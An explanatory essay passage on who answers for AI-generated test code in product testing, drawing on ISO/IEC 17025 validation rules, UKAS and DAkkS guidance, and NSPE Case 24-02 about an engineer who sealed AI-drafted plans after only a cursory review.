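Many manufacturers use independent laboratories to test their products. National accreditation bodies assess these laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. NATA, the Australian accreditation body, summarises the clauses in *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018). The laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except information from the customer. Before using software to collect, process or report data, it must validate the software. It must also authorise, document and validate every change to the software before putting the change into effect.

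A script that reads a balance and writes a verdict collects and processes data, so it would be hard to argue that it falls outside both this clause and another that requires the laboratory to check all calculations and data transfers. The wording leaves some doubt because the clause refers to laboratory information management systems, which suggests a large database more than a thirty-line script. Salingros (2024), in *Guidelines for the management of digitalised systems in laboratories*, notes that few of the standard's requirements mention computer systems explicitly, which makes them hard to apply.

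#### The wrong slope

Validation must show that the software suits the laboratory's own test method. A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives an example from plastics testing in *ISO/IEC 17025 in the Age of Automation* (2026). A machine stretches a sample and calculates its stiffness from the slope of the stress-strain curve. The standard method ASTM D638 calls for a secant, a line from the origin to a point on the curve, while ISO 527 calls for a chord, a line between two points on the curve.

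Suppose the stress is 1.2 megapascals (MPa) at 0.05% strain and 5.0 at 0.25%:

secant: 5.0 / 0.0025 = 2,000 MPa

chord: (5.0 − 1.2) / (0.0025 − 0.0005) = 1,900 MPa

If the customer requires at least 1,950 MPa under ISO 527, the plastic fails, but a script that calculates the secant modulus passes it. Both formulas are legitimate, so a model could easily pick the wrong one if the prompt only asked for "the modulus".

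#### Evidence of validation

*Good Laboratory Practice for Software Quality Assurance* (2019), a procedure for measurement laboratories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes checks that can supply the evidence. A reviewer compares each formula with the written method, repeats calculations by hand, and enters good and bad data to see whether the verdict changes. The reviewer also lists every constant in the software and compares it with its source. On such a list, the pump script's tolerance of 5 would appear next to a requirement in millilitres per hour, making the missing conversion fairly easy to see.

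NIST calls validating one's own software "extremely difficult" and advises small laboratories to take extra steps, such as having another laboratory evaluate their files. It also bars IT staff from validating technical software unless they understand the measurement. As with aircraft software, the engineer who prompted the model shouldn't be the only one to check the script.

#### Named people

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires the laboratory to authorise staff for particular work. According to NATA, this work includes developing and validating methods, analysing results, and reviewing and releasing them. Technical records must identify who carried out each activity and who checked the data. Somebody must review and authorise the results before the laboratory releases them, and the report must identify the person who authorised it.

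*The Assessment and Accreditation of Opinions and Interpretations using EN ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), from EA, the European association of accreditation bodies, distinguishes a pass from an expert opinion because a pass rests only on defined limits and a decision rule. Software can therefore determine whether an item passes, but the laboratory must still authorise the people who issue the result.

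The British and German accreditation bodies have applied these rules to AI. In March, UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) said that laboratories must not delegate final decisions on conformity to an AI system. They must also tell their accreditation body when they adopt AI, where they use it and how far they rely on it. If AI supports an essential step, they need a process to deal with automation bias. UKAS and DAkkS present these as existing requirements, not new ones. UKAS's earlier bulletin, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), also said that someone should be responsible for deciding whether an AI system is fit for purpose.

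Neither bulletin mentions generated test code, but it seems unwise for a laboratory to leave it unreported just because a frozen script is ordinary software. UKAS and DAkkS treat even the translation of technical documents as part of the assessment if the result depends on them, and test code affects the result more directly than a translation does.

A script error found later can be expensive because the laboratory has to work out which earlier results it affected, tell customers where necessary and recall the work. If the laboratory has recorded the script's version with every result, it can limit the search to the reports that used the faulty version.

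### The engineer who sealed AI-drafted plans

US states license engineers, who take professional responsibility for documents by putting a seal on them. Many engineers who test products for a manufacturer are unlicensed, so the licensing rules don't bind them, but those rules contain the most detailed account of what a signer must have done before signing.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on how its code of ethics applies to particular cases. Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and design documents for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A's mentor, who used to check such work, had recently retired. Engineer A used AI software to draft the report and a separate AI drafting tool, which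 was new to the market, for the design documents.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, then sealed it. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

NSPE's ethics board reached three conclusions:

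- Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations.
- Using AI for the plans was acceptable in itself, but failing to keep "responsible charge" of them was unethical.
- Engineer A had no duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when its role is significant.

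The last conclusion fits badly with the board's own view that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure. It is safer for an engineer to settle the matter in the contract.

#### Responsible charge

NSPE defines responsible charge as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing a finished document without having helped develop it is not enough.

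This requires more than a careful review. An engineer who receives a finished flow script and reads every line would not meet the requirement. One who first chose the six-minute run, worked out the limits of 9.5 and 10.5 millilitres and gave both to the model would have a much stronger case for having met it, and would probably notice a tolerance of 5 in the script.

However, the board doesn't draw the line very clearly. It accepted that the report had remained under Engineer A's "direction and control", although the software wrote the first draft and most of the checking came afterwards. Engineer A had gathered the information and refined the prompts, and the board may have counted this as taking part. The board compares AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor sets the constraints, challenges the proposals and makes sure they understand the result before accepting it.

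State rules make the idea legally binding. *Ethics Program* (2026), a training presentation on North Carolina's rules, explains that the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work, be able to change or reject it while it is in progress, and be able to answer questions about the decisions. A colleague could apply the last requirement to a test script by asking the signer, for example, why it waits ten seconds.

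### Does it matter who wrote the code?

| Rules | Who answers | Evidence | Does authorship matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The manufacturer | Intended use, risk, tests, issues, conclusion, names | No, but a new script comes with no supplier's validation |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | The laboratory | Validation before use and after changes, records of who did and checked the work | Validation is the same, but only authorised people may release results |
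| NSPE | The engineer who seals the work | Active involvement throughout, and at least as much scrutiny as human work would get | AI may draft, but the engineer must direct it |

One view is that it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the code, because the signer is responsible for all of it. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors states in its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* that the engineer keeps complete responsibility "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". The advantage is that customers always know whom to hold to account, and engineers can't blame the model. This approach also continues an old practice, since NSPE decided about 35 years ago that engineers could seal drawings made with computer-aided design.

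The opposing view is that a signature means little if the signer could not realistically have checked the work. Suppose an engineer has six minutes to review each of 300 generated scripts. Reviewers in experiments missed many faults even in very short pieces of code, so the customer would learn from the engineer's signatures who is responsible for the scripts, but very little about whether the pumps work.

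Defenders of full responsibility can answer that the engineer should refuse to sign. That is the right rule of conduct, but refusing delays the project, and the engineer's manager may have set the number of scripts.

The two views are compatible up to a point, because an engineer can be fully responsible for a signature that provides no assurance. The rules mostly recognise that a signature can fall short in this way. The FDA rates software as riskier when people review its verdicts less, accreditation bodies want laboratories to counter automation bias, and signing only at the end does not count as responsible charge.

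Who wrote the script also matters more to the evidence than the first view suggests. When a trained colleague writes it, the reviewer knows what that person is authorised to do and can ask why a line is there. A model can also produce an explanation, but it may be no more reliable than the script, so more of the evidence has to come from tests such as the one with the pump set to 106. It would also help if signers recorded what they checked, because a note such as "Limits compared with the requirement, four simulated cases run, wiring not checked" is far more useful to the next person than a name alone.

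### Engineer, employer and vendor

Suppose the faulty flow script reaches production and the manufacturer has to recall 2,000 pumps. The manufacturer is responsible to the FDA no matter who wrote the script. Contracts and national law determine whether it can recover any of the cost from the engineer or the model's vendor. The FDA's guidance and the laboratory standard don't settle this, and NSPE's opinion expressly excludes legal questions.

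Vendors try to settle responsibility for AI-generated code in advance. NI's terms, for example, leave the user responsible for ensuring that suggested code is safe and suitable. NSPE's policy statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would put more of the burden on developers. It says that people who design or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Because this is a professional society's proposal, it gives a manufacturer no claim against a vendor.

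The American Council of Engineering Companies' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) suggest that employers have a qualified person validate AI output, and that they may want an independent review by the engineer in responsible charge. The wording is cautious ("may", "will likely want to"), and a firm could adopt the guidelines without giving reviewers any more time.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors expects engineers to keep calculations and data inputs and outputs to show that they were in responsible charge. For a generated script, it would make sense to also keep the prompt, the model's version, the test results and the hours spent on review. These records could matter a great deal in a dispute. If they included an engineer's written warning that six minutes per script was too little, they would show that the employer also knew about the problem.
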